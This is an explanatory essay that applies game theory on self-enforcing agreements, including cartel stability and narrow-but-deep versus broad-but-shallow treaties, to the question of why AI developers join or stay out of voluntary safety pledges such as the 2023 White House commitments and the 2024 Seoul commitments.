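# Self-enforcing agreement theory and inducements to join industry-wide AI safety pledges

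## What are AI safety pledges, and why might a company refuse to join one?

An AI safety pledge is an AI developer's public promise to take certain precautions, such as testing a model before releasing it or guarding it against theft. Since 2023, governments have several times brought companies together to make joint pledges. Joining is voluntary, and some important companies have stayed out.

The companies that matter most are the frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The usual examples are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) defines frontier AI as models that can do a wide variety of tasks and match or exceed the most advanced models. A company that stops improving its models therefore eventually drops out of the group, and a newcomer with enough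 money and chips can enter it.

Many frontier developers have their own safety framework, a published policy that sets out which model capabilities the company treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. One such capability might be helping an amateur make a biological weapon. The company might then tighten security, restrict the model's release or, in the extreme case, not release it.

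A company that writes its own safety framework can also rewrite it, and it will be most tempted to do so when a rival is about to release something better. A joint pledge might help by setting a common minimum, which lets customers and governments compare companies. It can also give each company some assurance that its rivals are bearing the same costs, which is the main thing separate policies cannot provide.

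### The joint pledges so far

Four joint pledges stand out.

- In July 2023 President Biden's administration obtained the White House voluntary commitments from seven companies. They have no legal force.
- In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments obtained the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments from 16 organisations in North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East. These are voluntary too, and their main novelty was a promise to publish a safety framework.
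- In July 2025 the European Commission published the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice and invited developers to sign it. Signing is voluntary, but the code describes ways to meet duties under the EU's AI Act, which binds developers whether they sign or not.
- In September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is not legally enforceable, though Trump described it as "morally binding", according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

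Unlike the other pledges, the Accord began with a company asking its rivals to sign, with the government as host. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) first reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had the idea around the time of a state dinner. He sent a draft to the other executives before they met the president.

In a smaller arrangement in August 2026, several leading developers agreed at the White House to let the government review their frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the terms were not public, so the agreement does little to reassure rivals that did not take part.

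The 2023 commitments are worth reading closely because the later pledges grew out of them. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and eight promises. The companies would:

- test their systems before release, partly with independent experts;
- share information about risks with one another, with governments and with researchers;
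- protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy;
- help outsiders to find and report vulnerabilities;
- develop watermarks or other ways to mark AI-generated content;
- publish reports on what their systems can and cannot do;
- give priority to research on societal risks;
- build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

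A company would do some of this anyway, because its model weights are among its most valuable property and building useful AI is its business. Outside testing and frank public reporting could be a burden, but the text sets no minimum amount of testing and no deadline. PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), an Associated Press report from the day of the announcement, noted that the commitments also left open who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account.

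The administration presented the promises as an interim measure. When eight more companies joined in September, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described the commitments as "an important bridge to government action", with an executive order already in preparation. The administration had also said in July that it would seek legislation. A company that expected rules to follow might have signed partly to be heard on those rules, or to make them seem less urgent. These motives are a guess, but they illustrate how a promise with no penalty attached can still come with an inducement.

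All seven original companies signed again in Seoul. The text there repeated the eight promises, lightly reworded, as current best practice, so most of what it added for those companies was the safety framework.

No company's promise in these pledges depends on another's. Under the Accord, "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", as quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. If one signatory breaks its promise, the others have no right to compensation and no agreed way to respond.

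### Who pays for caution, and who benefits?

A company that delays a model for three months of testing loses sales and perhaps customers, and its engineers have to wait. But much of the benefit goes to the people an accident would have harmed and to other AI companies, which would also have faced the public anger and hurried legislation that followed.

Economists call something a public good if nobody can be kept from using it and one person's use leaves no less for others. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues apply this idea to AI in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. They argue that companies may spend too little on safety because each bears the costs of its own measures but cannot capture all of the benefits. Each company can also hope to free ride on the others' precautions, which means benefiting from their restraint without exercising restraint itself.

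Suppose two firms, A and B, each have a model ready and must decide whether to release it now or wait and test it. Waiting costs a firm $10 million. Each firm's testing lowers the risk of an accident that would damage both, and that reduction is worth $6 million to each of them. These figures are invented, and only their order matters. Waiting costs a firm more than the $6 million it gains from its own testing, but less than the $12 million the two firms gain together. In each cell below, the first number is A's gain and the second is B's, in millions of dollars.

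| | B waits | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 2, 2 | −4, 6 |
| A releases now | 6, −4 | 0, 0 |

If both wait, each receives 6 + 6 in benefits and gives up 10, so each ends up 2 ahead. If B waits, though, A gets 2 by waiting and 6 by releasing. If B releases, A loses 4 by waiting and nothing by releasing. Releasing is better for A in both cases, and the same goes for B, so both release and end up with 0 when each could have had 2. This can happen even if neither firm is reckless or ignorant and they agree entirely about the danger.

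Real companies may have more or less reason to wait than these two. A careful firm may lose customers to its rival while it waits, which makes releasing more attractive. But if a firm's own customers would suffer most from a faulty model, the testing might be worth 11 to that firm alone, and it would wait whatever the other did. Blomquist and colleagues raise a similar possibility for states, using the economist Mancur Olson's term "privileged group" for parties with enough at stake to supply a public good unaided. They also point out that some safety work advances a model's capabilities, which gives companies a commercial reason to do it. How much of AI safety is a net cost to the company that provides it is an empirical question, and their paper, which sets out a research agenda, does not try to measure it.

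So the free-riding argument is strongest for precautions that are expensive, delay a product and mainly protect strangers. It hardly applies to precautions that customers already demand.

### Staying out, cheating and signing an empty pledge

Suppose someone drafts a pledge that commits the two firms to wait and test. It can fail in several ways, which people often conflate when they complain that voluntary pledges do not work.

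A firm's refusal to sign is a failure of participation, which means joining a pledge and staying in it. Microsoft and Amazon had signed the 2023 and Seoul pledges but did not sign the Accord, even though Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the lunch where the other executives agreed to it (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*).

Companies that refuse to join a pledge are not always free riding. In 2024 Apple and Meta declined to join the EU AI Pact, a voluntary pledge that invited companies to start applying parts of the AI Act early. Over 100 companies signed it. According to The Independent's *Apple and Meta snub AI safety pact*, Meta said that it was concentrating on complying with the Act and might join the Pact later. If so, its refusal mainly affected when it would take precautions. A spokesperson's explanation is weak evidence,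 and Meta was in dispute with European regulators at the time. But Anthropic did not sign the Pact either, and that alone is little reason to think it was less careful than the companies that did.

A company may also think the pledge is a bad idea. Zuckerberg believes that each laboratory should set its own pace and that the industry should not try to coordinate one, according to a Vietnamese news report, *Dấu ấn Mark Zuckerberg trong thỏa thuận AI của Nhà Trắng* (2026). Someone who believes this would refuse a joint delay even if it did him no harm. Joining may also carry legal risk, because competition authorities and courts are suspicious of rivals who agree to hold back a product. Plaintiffs have already sued over an alleged agreement among AI companies to "pace" development, as the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) mentions. A cautious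 lawyer might advise a company to take precautions on its own without signing a pledge.

A firm can also fail to comply, meaning that it signs the pledge but releases early anyway. In the table, it gets the same payoff of 6 as a firm that openly refuses, and it also gets a signatory's good reputation. Catching a violation requires precise terms and someone able to check whether firms follow them. If one of the 2023 signatories had cut its outside testing to a single afternoon, it would have been hard to show that it had broken its pledge, because the text did not specify how much testing was enough.

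Finally, every firm can sign a pledge and comply with it without anything changing, if the pledge contains only what they already planned to do. If both firms had planned a week of testing, for example, both could sign a promise to test for a week without changing their behavior. Economists who study treaties distinguish an agreement's breadth, which is how many of the relevant parties sign, from its depth, which is how far it changes what they would have done anyway. Announcements tend to lead with breadth, which is easy to count. Assessing depth requires a judgement about what would have happened without the agreement, and the answer can differ between signatories to the same text. The Accord's requirement of an internal safety team, for instance, adds little for the many developers that, as Crowell & Moring observe, already have one, but it could mean real work for a company that does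 not.

These failures need different remedies. Inspectors can catch a company that breaks the pledge, but they have no power over one that never signed. Stricter terms would fix a pledge that requires too little, but they would also give companies more reason not to join.

### Making it expensive to stay out

One remedy for non-participation is an outsider penalty, a loss that a party suffers because it has not joined or does not meet the agreed standard. In the two-firm case, suppose that any firm that releases without testing loses 5. A firm that releases while the other waits now gets 6 − 5 = 1, which is less than the 2 it would get by waiting. If both release, each gets −5, which is less than the −4 it would get by waiting. Each firm therefore prefers to wait whatever its rival does, as it would under any penalty above 4.

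If the penalty fell only on firms that had not signed, both firms would sign to avoid it and then release early. This would replace the participation problem with a compliance problem. A penalty for skipping the testing would avoid that, but someone would have to check that firms had done the testing.

Penalties can take forms other than fines. A chip maker could refuse to supply a company below the standard, an insurer could charge it more, and a government could decline to buy from it. Companies could also write penalties into a contract among themselves. Rewards for members can work too. If signatories shared information about attacks and accidents only with one another, that part of safety would become what economists call a club good, meaning one from which its owners can exclude others.

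As Stan notes, the Accord set no penalties. Such penalties are rare because they also hurt whoever imposes them. A supplier that turns away a large customer loses the sale, perhaps to a less scrupulous competitor, and a government that shuts out a leading developer deprives its own agencies of the product. Whoever imposes the penalty needs a reason to accept that loss, and may be as tempted as the AI companies to leave the job to someone else. This leaves open who, if anyone, could make staying out worse for a company than joining.

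## Why does theory predict that few parties will join a demanding agreement?

In the two-firm case, each firm does better by releasing early whatever its rival does. That case leaves out the fact that, in negotiations, the firms that sign can decide how much to promise once they know who else is joining. If a firm stays out, the others may promise less. A self-enforcing agreement is one that parties join and keep because they benefit from doing so, with no outside authority to compel them. It depends on how signatories respond when a firm stays out. Economists who modelled this response found that it is usually strong enough to keep a few parties in but too weak to keep many.

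### From cartels to treaties

The idea comes from the study of cartels. Firms in a cartel limit output to raise the price, and a firm outside the cartel can sell at the same high price without limiting its own. The economist George Stigler remarked in 1950 that the promoter of a merger could expect "almost every encouragement, in fact, except participation" from other firms. By this reasoning, cartels should always fall apart.

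d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues (1983), in *On the stability of collusive price leadership*, showed that the argument is incomplete. When a firm leaves a cartel, the price falls, and it falls for the leaver too. So a firm that is thinking of leaving should compare its present profit with what it would earn outside a smaller cartel, which may be less. Write M(k) for a member's profit when the cartel has k firms, and O(k) for an outsider's. The cartel is stable if it meets two conditions:

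- **Internal stability:** no member gains by leaving, so O(k−1) ≤ M(k).
- **External stability:** no outsider gains by joining, so M(k+1) ≤ O(k).

A set of signatories that meets both conditions is a stable coalition. D'Aspremont and colleagues proved that at least one always exists when there is a finite number of identical firms. Their proof starts with a cartel of one firm and adds firms one at a time, as long as each newcomer gains by joining. The process must stop, either because no other firm wants to join or because every firm has joined.

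It may stop early, though. In their worked example, the only stable cartel in an industry of four or more firms has three members. In an industry of 400 firms, 397 would therefore stay outside the cartel.

A country that cuts pollution is in much the same position as a firm that cuts output, because it bears the cost and outsiders share the benefit. In the early 1990s several economists applied the stability conditions to environmental treaties. In *International environment conventions*, Hoel (1992) studied treaties in which every member cuts emissions by the same percentage. In *Strategies for the International Protection*, Carraro and Siniscalco (1991) found that only a small number of countries would cooperate. Payments between countries could bring in more, but the published version, *Strategies for the international protection of the environment* (1993), added that this required some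 form of commitment, which sovereign countries find hard to give. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) concluded from two different models that treaties can do little when many countries share a resource.

### Where the number three comes from

*On International Cooperation* (Harstad 2024) gives a short version of the theory with two stages. In the first, every party decides whether to join. In the second, the signatories choose how much each of them will restrain itself to maximize their combined payoff, while each outsider maximizes its own.

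Let x be a party's restraint beyond what it would exercise for its own sake. This is a measure of the agreement's depth. Each party's payoff is

−b·x²/2 + c × (the sum of the others' restraint).

c is what a party gains from one unit of restraint by another party, and b determines how costly restraint is. Because x is squared, doubling one's restraint quadruples its cost. The formula has no term for the benefit a party gets from its own restraint, because x measures only restraint beyond what the party has private reasons to exercise.

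An outsider therefore chooses x = 0. Signatories choose more. If there are m of them, a unit of restraint by one is worth c to each of the other m−1, so they keep increasing x until the cost of the next unit, b·x, has risen to (m−1)c. That gives

x = (m−1)c/b.

The more signatories there are, the more each one has to do, because each one's restraint now benefits more members.

Suppose one signatory leaves. It stops exercising restraint and saves the whole cost, b·x²/2, which comes to (m−1)²c²/(2b). The m−1 parties that remain are now a smaller coalition, so each of them reduces its restraint by c/b. The leaver loses c for every unit of that reduction, or (m−1)c²/b altogether. Staying in pays if the loss is at least as large as the saving:

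(m−1)c²/b ≥ (m−1)²c²/(2b).

Dividing both sides by (m−1)c²/b leaves 1 ≥ (m−1)/2, or m ≤ 3.

Surprisingly, neither b nor c appears in the answer. Greater danger does not make parties keener to join, because if c doubles, the signatories double their restraint. Each would then save four times as much by leaving but also lose four times as much, so the comparison is unchanged. Making restraint cheaper has no effect on the number either, because the signatories do more of it. The comparison does change with m, because the saving from leaving grows with the square of m−1, while the loss grows only in proportion to m−1.

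With three signatories the two sides are equal, so each signatory is indifferent between staying and leaving. A coalition of two is therefore also stable. Having no agreement is stable too, because a party that signed alone would change nothing. Economists usually assume that an indifferent party signs, so they report the answer as three.

### Six firms

Suppose six AI firms are considering a joint pledge to hold back in some costly way, and b and c both equal 1. The table shows how each firm's payoff depends on how many sign. The last column gives the payoff of a signatory that leaves while the others stay.

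| Signatories | Restraint by each | Payoff to each signatory | Payoff to each outsider | Total for all six | Payoff to a leaver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0 | 0 | – |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 24 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 4.5 | 12 | 42 | 6 |
| 5 | 4 | 8 | 20 | 60 | 12 |
| 6 | 5 | 12.5 | – | 75 | 20 |

If three firms sign, each of them gets 2 and each of the three outsiders gets 6, for a total of 24. If all six sign, each gets 12.5, for a total of 75, so every firm is better off, including the three that were free riding. But the agreement of six does not last, because a firm gains by leaving it. The leaver saves 12.5 in costs, and the other five each reduce their restraint from 5 to 4, which lowers the leaver's benefit by only 5, so it ends up with 20. A second firm can then raise its payoff from 8 to 12 by leaving, and a third can raise its payoff from 4.5 to 6,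 after which the departures stop with three signatories left.

These three firms obtain about a third of the possible gain. The fraction shrinks quickly as the number of parties grows. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization has published a ten-country calculation using Barrett's version of the model. Three countries sign, and total net benefits rise from 38,000 to 57,200. Full cooperation would have raised them to 200,000, so the agreement achieves 12% of the possible gain. With twenty firms and the payoffs in the table, the fraction would be 3%.

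The model does not explain which three firms will sign, and every firm would rather be one of the outsiders. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1997) found that in a related model, where countries choose in turn, the first to choose all stay out and the last few sign. A firm therefore has an advantage if it can credibly announce early that it will never join. FAO points out that differences between the parties may also determine who signs, because some gain more from joining than others.

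### Large coalitions and small gains

In the six-firm example, the size of the danger has no effect on how many firms sign. With other payoffs it can have an effect, and a greater danger then tends to mean fewer signatories. Barrett's 1997 paper shows this with a simpler choice, in which each country either takes a fixed measure or does not. The measure costs the country that takes it a set amount and benefits every country equally, including that one.

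Suppose a measure costs the country that takes it 4 and benefits every country by 3. No country would act alone, but two would gain by acting together, since each would receive 6 at a cost of 4. A third country would stay out because joining would cost it 4 and its own measure would bring it only 3. The coalition therefore remains at two, even in a world of 150 countries where full cooperation would give each a net benefit of 446.

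If the cost is instead 149 and the benefit 1, even 149 countries acting together would only break even, but all 150 would gain 1 each. All 150 can be expected to sign, because if any country left, the others would no longer gain from the agreement and would abandon it, and the country that left would lose its gain of 1.

So the agreement worth 446 to each country attracts two signatories, and the one worth 1 attracts all 150. The difference depends on how the remaining signatories respond when a country leaves. If the measure is well worth taking, they continue it, and the country leaving knows they will. It has no reason to believe a threat to stop, because stopping would hurt the countries making the threat. If the agreement is barely worth having, the others would stop, so each country has a reason to stay.

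FAO reports a similar result for a model in which the benefits of abatement diminish as countries do more of it. The number of signatories can be anything from none to all, but when many countries share the problem, most of them sign only if cooperation would achieve little more than acting alone. This finding applies to particular kinds of payoff, so it does not imply that an agreement with many signatories must be worthless.

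### Joining and then cheating

So far every signatory has kept its promise. Suppose instead that all six firms sign and one cheats. The others will hold back until they notice, and until then the cheater gets 25, more than the 20 it would get by leaving openly.

What might stop it is the future. Harstad considers a repeated version in which the parties choose their restraint again in every period, and in which any violation makes all of them abandon restraint for good. Let δ be the discount factor, the value today of a payoff of 1 in the next period. A firm that complies gets 12.5 in every period, and this stream is worth 12.5/(1−δ). A firm that cheats gets 25 once and nothing afterwards. Complying is at least as good if

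12.5/(1−δ) ≥ 25, which means δ ≥ 1/2.

The same threshold applies to a coalition of any size. At the level of restraint that signatories choose, each one's cost is always half the benefit it receives from the others, so cheating doubles its payoff for one period.

The discount factor of one half applies to the time it takes other firms to notice a violation and respond. If that takes a year, most firms would meet the condition, because a firm that valued next year's profit at only half of this year's would be unusually impatient or close to bankruptcy. A firm with a discount factor of 0.9 a year would comply if it expected to be caught within six years, but would cheat if it expected to go uncaught for seven. Harstad also considers violations that nobody notices. If each violation has only an even chance of triggering the collapse, his condition requires a discount factor of at least two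 thirds.

This result is much more hopeful than three signatories out of six, but it concerns compliance and assumes that firms participate. A firm that never signed has not violated the agreement, and the agreement does not require the others to stop cooperating in response.

All six firms could declare that none of them will hold back unless everyone signs, but this threat is hard to make credible because, as Barrett argues, parties who can negotiate an agreement can also renegotiate it. If one firm refused to sign or broke the agreement, carrying out the threat would leave no restraint at all, and all the firms would do better by forgiving the offender and starting again. If firms expect this, the threat won't deter them from refusing or cheating.

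He therefore looks for a punishment that the others would want to carry out. In the one he proposes, "Getting-Even", the offender makes amends by cooperating for a time while the others do not. The others will carry this out only if they gain at least as much from it as from returning immediately to full cooperation. In a large group with much to gain from cooperating, they gain less, because punishing one offender means giving up everybody else's contributions. The number of parties is therefore limited again, however patient they are. In the case with a cost of 4 and a benefit of 3, the limit is again two.

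Barrett concludes that the main problem is deterring free riders, and that compliance largely follows from solving it, since the worst a cheat can do is behave like a party that has left. Harstad thinks compliance is arguably harder to secure than participation, because a cheat benefits from the others' full restraint until it is caught. They differ mostly in how they treat time. Barrett assumes parties care about the future almost as much as the present, so one period of undetected cheating hardly matters. Where violations can stay hidden for years, Harstad's view seems the better guide.

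### Why are real treaties larger?

Most environmental treaties have many more than three signatories. Economists call this mismatch with theory the "paradox of international agreements". In *International Cooperation to Resolve International Pollution Problems*, Finus (2004) counted 22 parties to the Helsinki Protocol on sulphur emissions and 38 industrialised countries that originally accepted emission ceilings under the Kyoto Protocol on climate change.

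Part of the explanation is that signing often commits a country to very little. The framework conventions that preceded these protocols mostly declared concern and good intentions, and they had more parties. The air pollution convention that preceded the Helsinki Protocol had 48, and the climate convention that preceded the Kyoto Protocol had 186. Finus cites studies suggesting that even the cuts agreed in protocols, including Helsinki and Kyoto, were close to what the countries would have made out of self-interest. If so, these treaties do not contradict the prediction about demanding agreements, but they do contradict the assumption that signatories choose the level of restraint that is best for them as a group. Signatories might deliberately settle for less, perhaps because weaker terms attract more countries.

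This defence of the theory could easily become circular, by counting every broad treaty as shallow just because the theory predicts it. It needs separate evidence of whether each treaty changed behaviour. The number three may also be wrong, and economists have questioned several of the assumptions behind it.

#### The shape of costs and benefits

Karp and Simon (2013), in *Participation games and international environmental agreements*, objected that the consensus on small coalitions rested on a few convenient formulas. They assumed no particular formula and found conditions under which a coalition can be large even when the potential gains are also large.

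The predicted number of signatories depends on the payoff formula. In the calculations that FAO reports, a payoff like Harstad's gives three signatories, a different cost curve gives two, and a cost that rises linearly can give none. Sartzetakis and Diamantoudi, in *Stable International Environmental Agreements*, solved what they describe as the literature's main model and found that two, three or four countries would sign. All of these numbers are small, but that may partly be because the models are similar.

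An invented example shows how a large coalition with large gains could form. Suppose each of six firms can take a cheap precaution, which costs it 0.25 and is worth 10 to each of the others, and an expensive one, which costs it 4.5 and is worth 1 to each of the others. If all six sign, they will take both precautions, because even the expensive one brings the other five firms 5 in total. Each firm ends up with 50.25. If one firm left, each remaining member's expensive precaution would be worth only 4 to the other members, less than it costs, so they would drop it and keep the cheap one. The firm that left would get 50, slightly less than if it had stayed, so no firm has a reason to leave.

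Nearly all of the benefit comes from the cheap precaution, but the expensive one keeps firms in the coalition because the remaining firms would drop it if one left. However, a coalition of two is also stable here, so six firms starting with no coalition might get stuck at two. The chapter *Formation of International Environmental Agreements* identifies other features that can keep a larger coalition stable, such as fixed costs of setting up an abatement programme.

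In the six-firm example, outsiders do not change their behaviour when signatories hold back. In reality, a country outside a climate treaty may burn more fuel because the signatories' restraint has made fuel cheaper. *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations* (Carraro and Marchiori, 2004) notes that this effect, which economists call leakage, strengthens the incentive to free ride.

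#### More than one agreement

Most of these models allow only one coalition. Harstad calls this unreasonable, since outsiders could form their own agreement. The six firms could split into two pledges of three. Each firm would get 2 from its own pledge, as before, and 6 from the other group's restraint, so the total would be 48 instead of 24. No firm would gain by leaving its group or switching to the other. Two modest pledges might therefore achieve more than one, although the total would still be well short of the 75 the firms could get if they all cooperated.

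#### Looking further ahead

A firm that leaves the group of six in the table expects the other five to stay. That is short-sighted, because the table shows that more firms would then leave. Harstad describes what happens if parties are farsighted and consider where the chain of departures will end. He assumes that firms can leave but cannot return.

A coalition of three is still stable. Four is unstable because one firm can leave and the other three will stay. If a firm left a coalition of five, a second would follow, and the coalition would shrink to three. The first firm to leave would end up with 6, less than the 8 it gets by staying, so five is stable. Six is unstable because one firm can leave and rely on the other five to stay. In a larger industry, the next stable size is eight.

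For the six firms, this would raise the total from 24 to 60, with only one firm outside. But the result assumes that a coalition of three holds, even though each member is indifferent between staying and leaving. If indifferent firms leave instead, the stable coalition sizes become two, four and six, and all six firms cooperate. A prediction that depends on how firms break ties should not inspire much confidence. Still, it is plausible that a company may hesitate to leave a pledge if it thinks others will follow.

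#### What happens after a departure

Some economists are even more optimistic and argue that everyone can belong to a single stable agreement. Tulkens (1997), in *Co-operation vs. Free Riding in International Environmental Affairs*, contrasts this "grand stable coalition" thesis, which is inspired by cooperative game theory, with the small-coalition literature. One way to get this result is to assume that the coalition dissolves as soon as anyone leaves. In the six-firm example, a leaver would then get 0 instead of 20, so no firm would leave.

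The number of parties that join also depends on the rules of negotiation. *Stable Coalitions* compares several sets of rules, which differ in whether parties decide at the same time or in turn, whether members can refuse newcomers, and how each party expects the others to react. The resulting coalitions range from a few signatories to all parties.

For a voluntary pledge, the least believable of these assumptions is that the other firms would dissolve it if one of the six left. The remaining five could still get 8 each by continuing, and would get nothing by dissolving it. A penalty aimed only at the firm that left would not require the others to give up those gains.

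## Does asking less of signatories bring in more of them?

The less restraint a pledge requires, the less a firm gains by leaving it. But each member then does less good, so asking less makes sense only if the extra members make up the difference. Economists describe this as a choice between "narrow but deep" and "broad but shallow" agreements.

The models in the previous section mostly don't let signatories accept weaker terms to attract more members, because signatories pick whatever restraint is best for them as a group. In *Consensus Treaties*, Barrett (2002) instead had countries first insist on full participation, then look for the most valuable terms on which every country would join. He concluded that countries often do better with such a treaty, although he had to weaken the usual assumption about how rational they are.

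### How a small concession keeps a firm in

In the six-firm example, a coalition of four breaks up because each member gets 4.5 by staying and 6 by leaving. Suppose the firms agree that a coalition of any size will do a tenth less than would be best for it. Each of the four now gets about 4.46, only slightly less than before, because the last bit of restraint cost them nearly as much as it was worth to the group. But a firm that left would now get 5.4. Its payoff falls more because it loses some of the benefit of the others' restraint and saves no costs in return. If the firms lower their aims to two-thirds of what is best for the group, staying and leaving are both worth 4, and the coalition of four holds.

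Finus (2004) showed in *Modesty Pays* that asking less of signatories works for a family of payoffs. Under his assumptions, asking for up to a quarter less always strengthens the incentive to stay. Finus and Maus concluded in the later version, *Modesty may pay!*, that modest targets can explain why some treaties have more members and achieve more than the standard theory predicts, though such treaties never capture the full gain from cooperation.

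Harstad reduces the idea to one number, w, which is the weight a signatory gives to each other signatory's payoff relative to its own. At w = 1 the signatories do what is best for the group, as before. At w = 0 each looks after itself, and the agreement changes nothing. In between, each of m signatories chooses

x = w(m−1)c/b.

As before, a firm stays if the loss from leaving is at least as large as the saving. With the new x, this means

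w(m−1)c²/b ≥ w²(m−1)²c²/(2b), which simplifies to m ≤ 1 + 2/w.

With w = 1, the formula gives the familiar result of three members. A smaller w allows more members because the saving from leaving falls with the square of w, while the loss from leaving falls only in proportion to w. The table applies the formula to the six firms, with b and c still equal to 1.

| w | Signatories | Restraint by each | Payoff to each signatory | Payoff to each outsider | Total for all six |
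|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 24 |
| 2/3 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 2 | 6 | 10 | 40 |
| 0.4 | 6 | 2 | 8 | – | 48 |
| 0.2 | 6 | 1 | 4.5 | – | 27 |
| 0.1 | 6 | 0.5 | 2.4 | – | 14 |

At w = 0.4 all six firms sign and each gets 8. The total is 48, twice what the deep coalition of three achieves. Even the three former free riders gain, since they had 6 before.

The word "shallow" is a little misleading here, because each of the six firms holds back by 2, as much as each member of the deep coalition did. The agreement is shallow only compared with the restraint of 5 that would be best for six firms together. In the model, six firms can sustain the effort that three could, provided they don't try to do more and, as before, that indifferent firms choose to sign. This does not mean that firms can get the same result by promising less than three committed firms would.

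### When the terms become too weak

Once all six firms have joined, lowering w further brings in no more firms and only reduces how much each one holds back. The pledge of six still beats the deep coalition of three at w = 0.2, with a total of 27 against 24, but not at w = 0.1. The totals are equal when each firm in the pledge of six holds back by about 0.9. A firm that expects to be a free rider would get 6 if the other three went ahead without it, so it prefers the pledge of six only if each firm holds back by at least 1.4.

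Shallow terms are also a mistake when many parties would join a demanding agreement anyway. Harstad gives the example of EU countries, which cannot easily stay out of a treaty that the other members have joined. If five of the six firms would sign whatever the terms, a restraint of 4 would give a total of 60, more than the 48 from the pledge of six, even though the sixth firm would free-ride. With only four such firms, the total would be 42, and the pledge of six would be better. Harstad's general condition is that weaker terms are better when there are many potential members and few of them would join regardless.

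But an agreement can set different requirements for different firms. Suppose three of six firms are willing to hold back by 2 and the other three by only 1. A uniform pledge that all six accept yields a total of 27, but if each firm holds back as much as it is willing to, the total is 37.5. Climate negotiators call this "common but differentiated responsibilities".

Modest terms also help with compliance. In the repeated version of the game, signatories keep their promises if the discount factor is at least w/2. For the six firms at w = 0.4, the threshold is 0.2, compared with 0.5 at w = 1. A firm with a discount factor of 0.9 a year would then comply even if it expected a violation to go unnoticed for fifteen years.

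Harstad suggests that signatories give each other's interests a weight below 1 because of the way they bargain. Under the Kyoto Protocol, 37 countries accepted legally binding cuts from a central negotiation. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, 195 countries write their own pledges, which are not binding. A country that writes its own pledge has a reason to offer somewhat more than suits it if it fears that the others may refuse to accept or ratify a poor agreement. The result lies between what self-interest alone would produce and what would be best for the group. Kyoto and Paris fit this account, but they are only two cases, and much else changed in the eighteen years between them.

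### An experiment with 500 students

Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm, in *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, tested the trade-off at the University of Magdeburg in 2009. They put 500 students into groups of ten, and each group played the same game for ten rounds. In every round a player contributed between 0 and 100 points to a common project and earned

10 × (everyone's contributions) − (own contribution)².

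A player who cared only about money would contribute 5, while the group would do best if everyone contributed 50. The experimenters paid out one randomly chosen round, and players earned about €11 on average.

Each group played under one of five sets of rules. Under the first, players contributed whatever they liked. Under "full terms", players could join a coalition whose members had to contribute what was best for the coalition. "Half terms" required half as much, which theory predicted would raise membership from three to six. Under the fourth set, players decided whether to join, learned how many others had joined, and then each member proposed a minimum contribution. The lowest proposal bound all members. The fifth set used the same procedure but required everyone to join.

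| Rules | Average coalition | Average contribution | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free contributions | – | 12.3 | 21% |
| Coalition on full terms | 3.5 | 12.1 | 24% |
| Coalition on half terms | 3.2 | 8.5 | 12% |
| Coalition members set the minimum | 5.1 | 14.8 | 29% |
| All ten players set the minimum | – | 22.1 | 47% |

The prediction for full terms was nearly right, but the one for half terms was wrong. The easier terms brought in no more members, and the groups contributed less than they did with no coalition.

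This result counts against the theory, but the stakes were small. Under the payoff formula, if three players had joined on half terms, a fourth would have earned 600 tokens by joining and 550 by staying out. The difference was worth 50 cents, and only if that round was the one paid out. A company with a billion dollars at stake would calculate more carefully but, unlike the students, wouldn't know the exact payoffs.

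More players joined when members set the terms themselves. Dannenberg and colleagues suggest that joining felt less risky because members could see how many free riders they faced before they committed to anything. Players may also prefer rules they helped to write. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because the members who set the terms also knew the number of free riders. The larger coalitions also asked less of their members. On average, members contributed 83% of what would have been best for the coalition. The agreed minimum, measured as a share of that optimum, fell by about seven percentage points with each additional member. In 65% of cases, members gave exactly the minimum.

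The students accepted weaker commitments in return for wider participation, but only when they controlled the terms. AI companies are in a similar position, since they have had a large say in what their joint pledges require.

### Seoul: each company sets its own threshold

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 brought together companies that rarely sign the same document. ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety* lists Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu AI among the 16 signatories. Michelle Donelan, then the UK technology secretary, stressed that companies from China and the United Arab Emirates had also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks.

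That promise is very demanding on its own, since it could require a company to abandon its main product. But the Seoul text lets each company set its own thresholds for intolerable risk. The company explains how it arrived at them and takes advice from others, such as its home government, where it considers this appropriate. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise even if one stops when a model could help an amateur make a known pathogen and the other stops only when a model could help an expert design a new one.

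This resembles the Paris Agreement, with safety frameworks in place of national pledges, but the Seoul process lacked the step that gives countries a reason to offer more than they want to. The companies signed first and had until the Paris AI summit in February 2025 to publish their frameworks. By then, no signatory could reject another's weak framework or make its own participation depend on a better one. In Harstad's terms, nothing in the procedure pushed w above zero. Companies that set strict thresholds had other reasons, such as their own beliefs, their reputation or the hope of influencing regulation.

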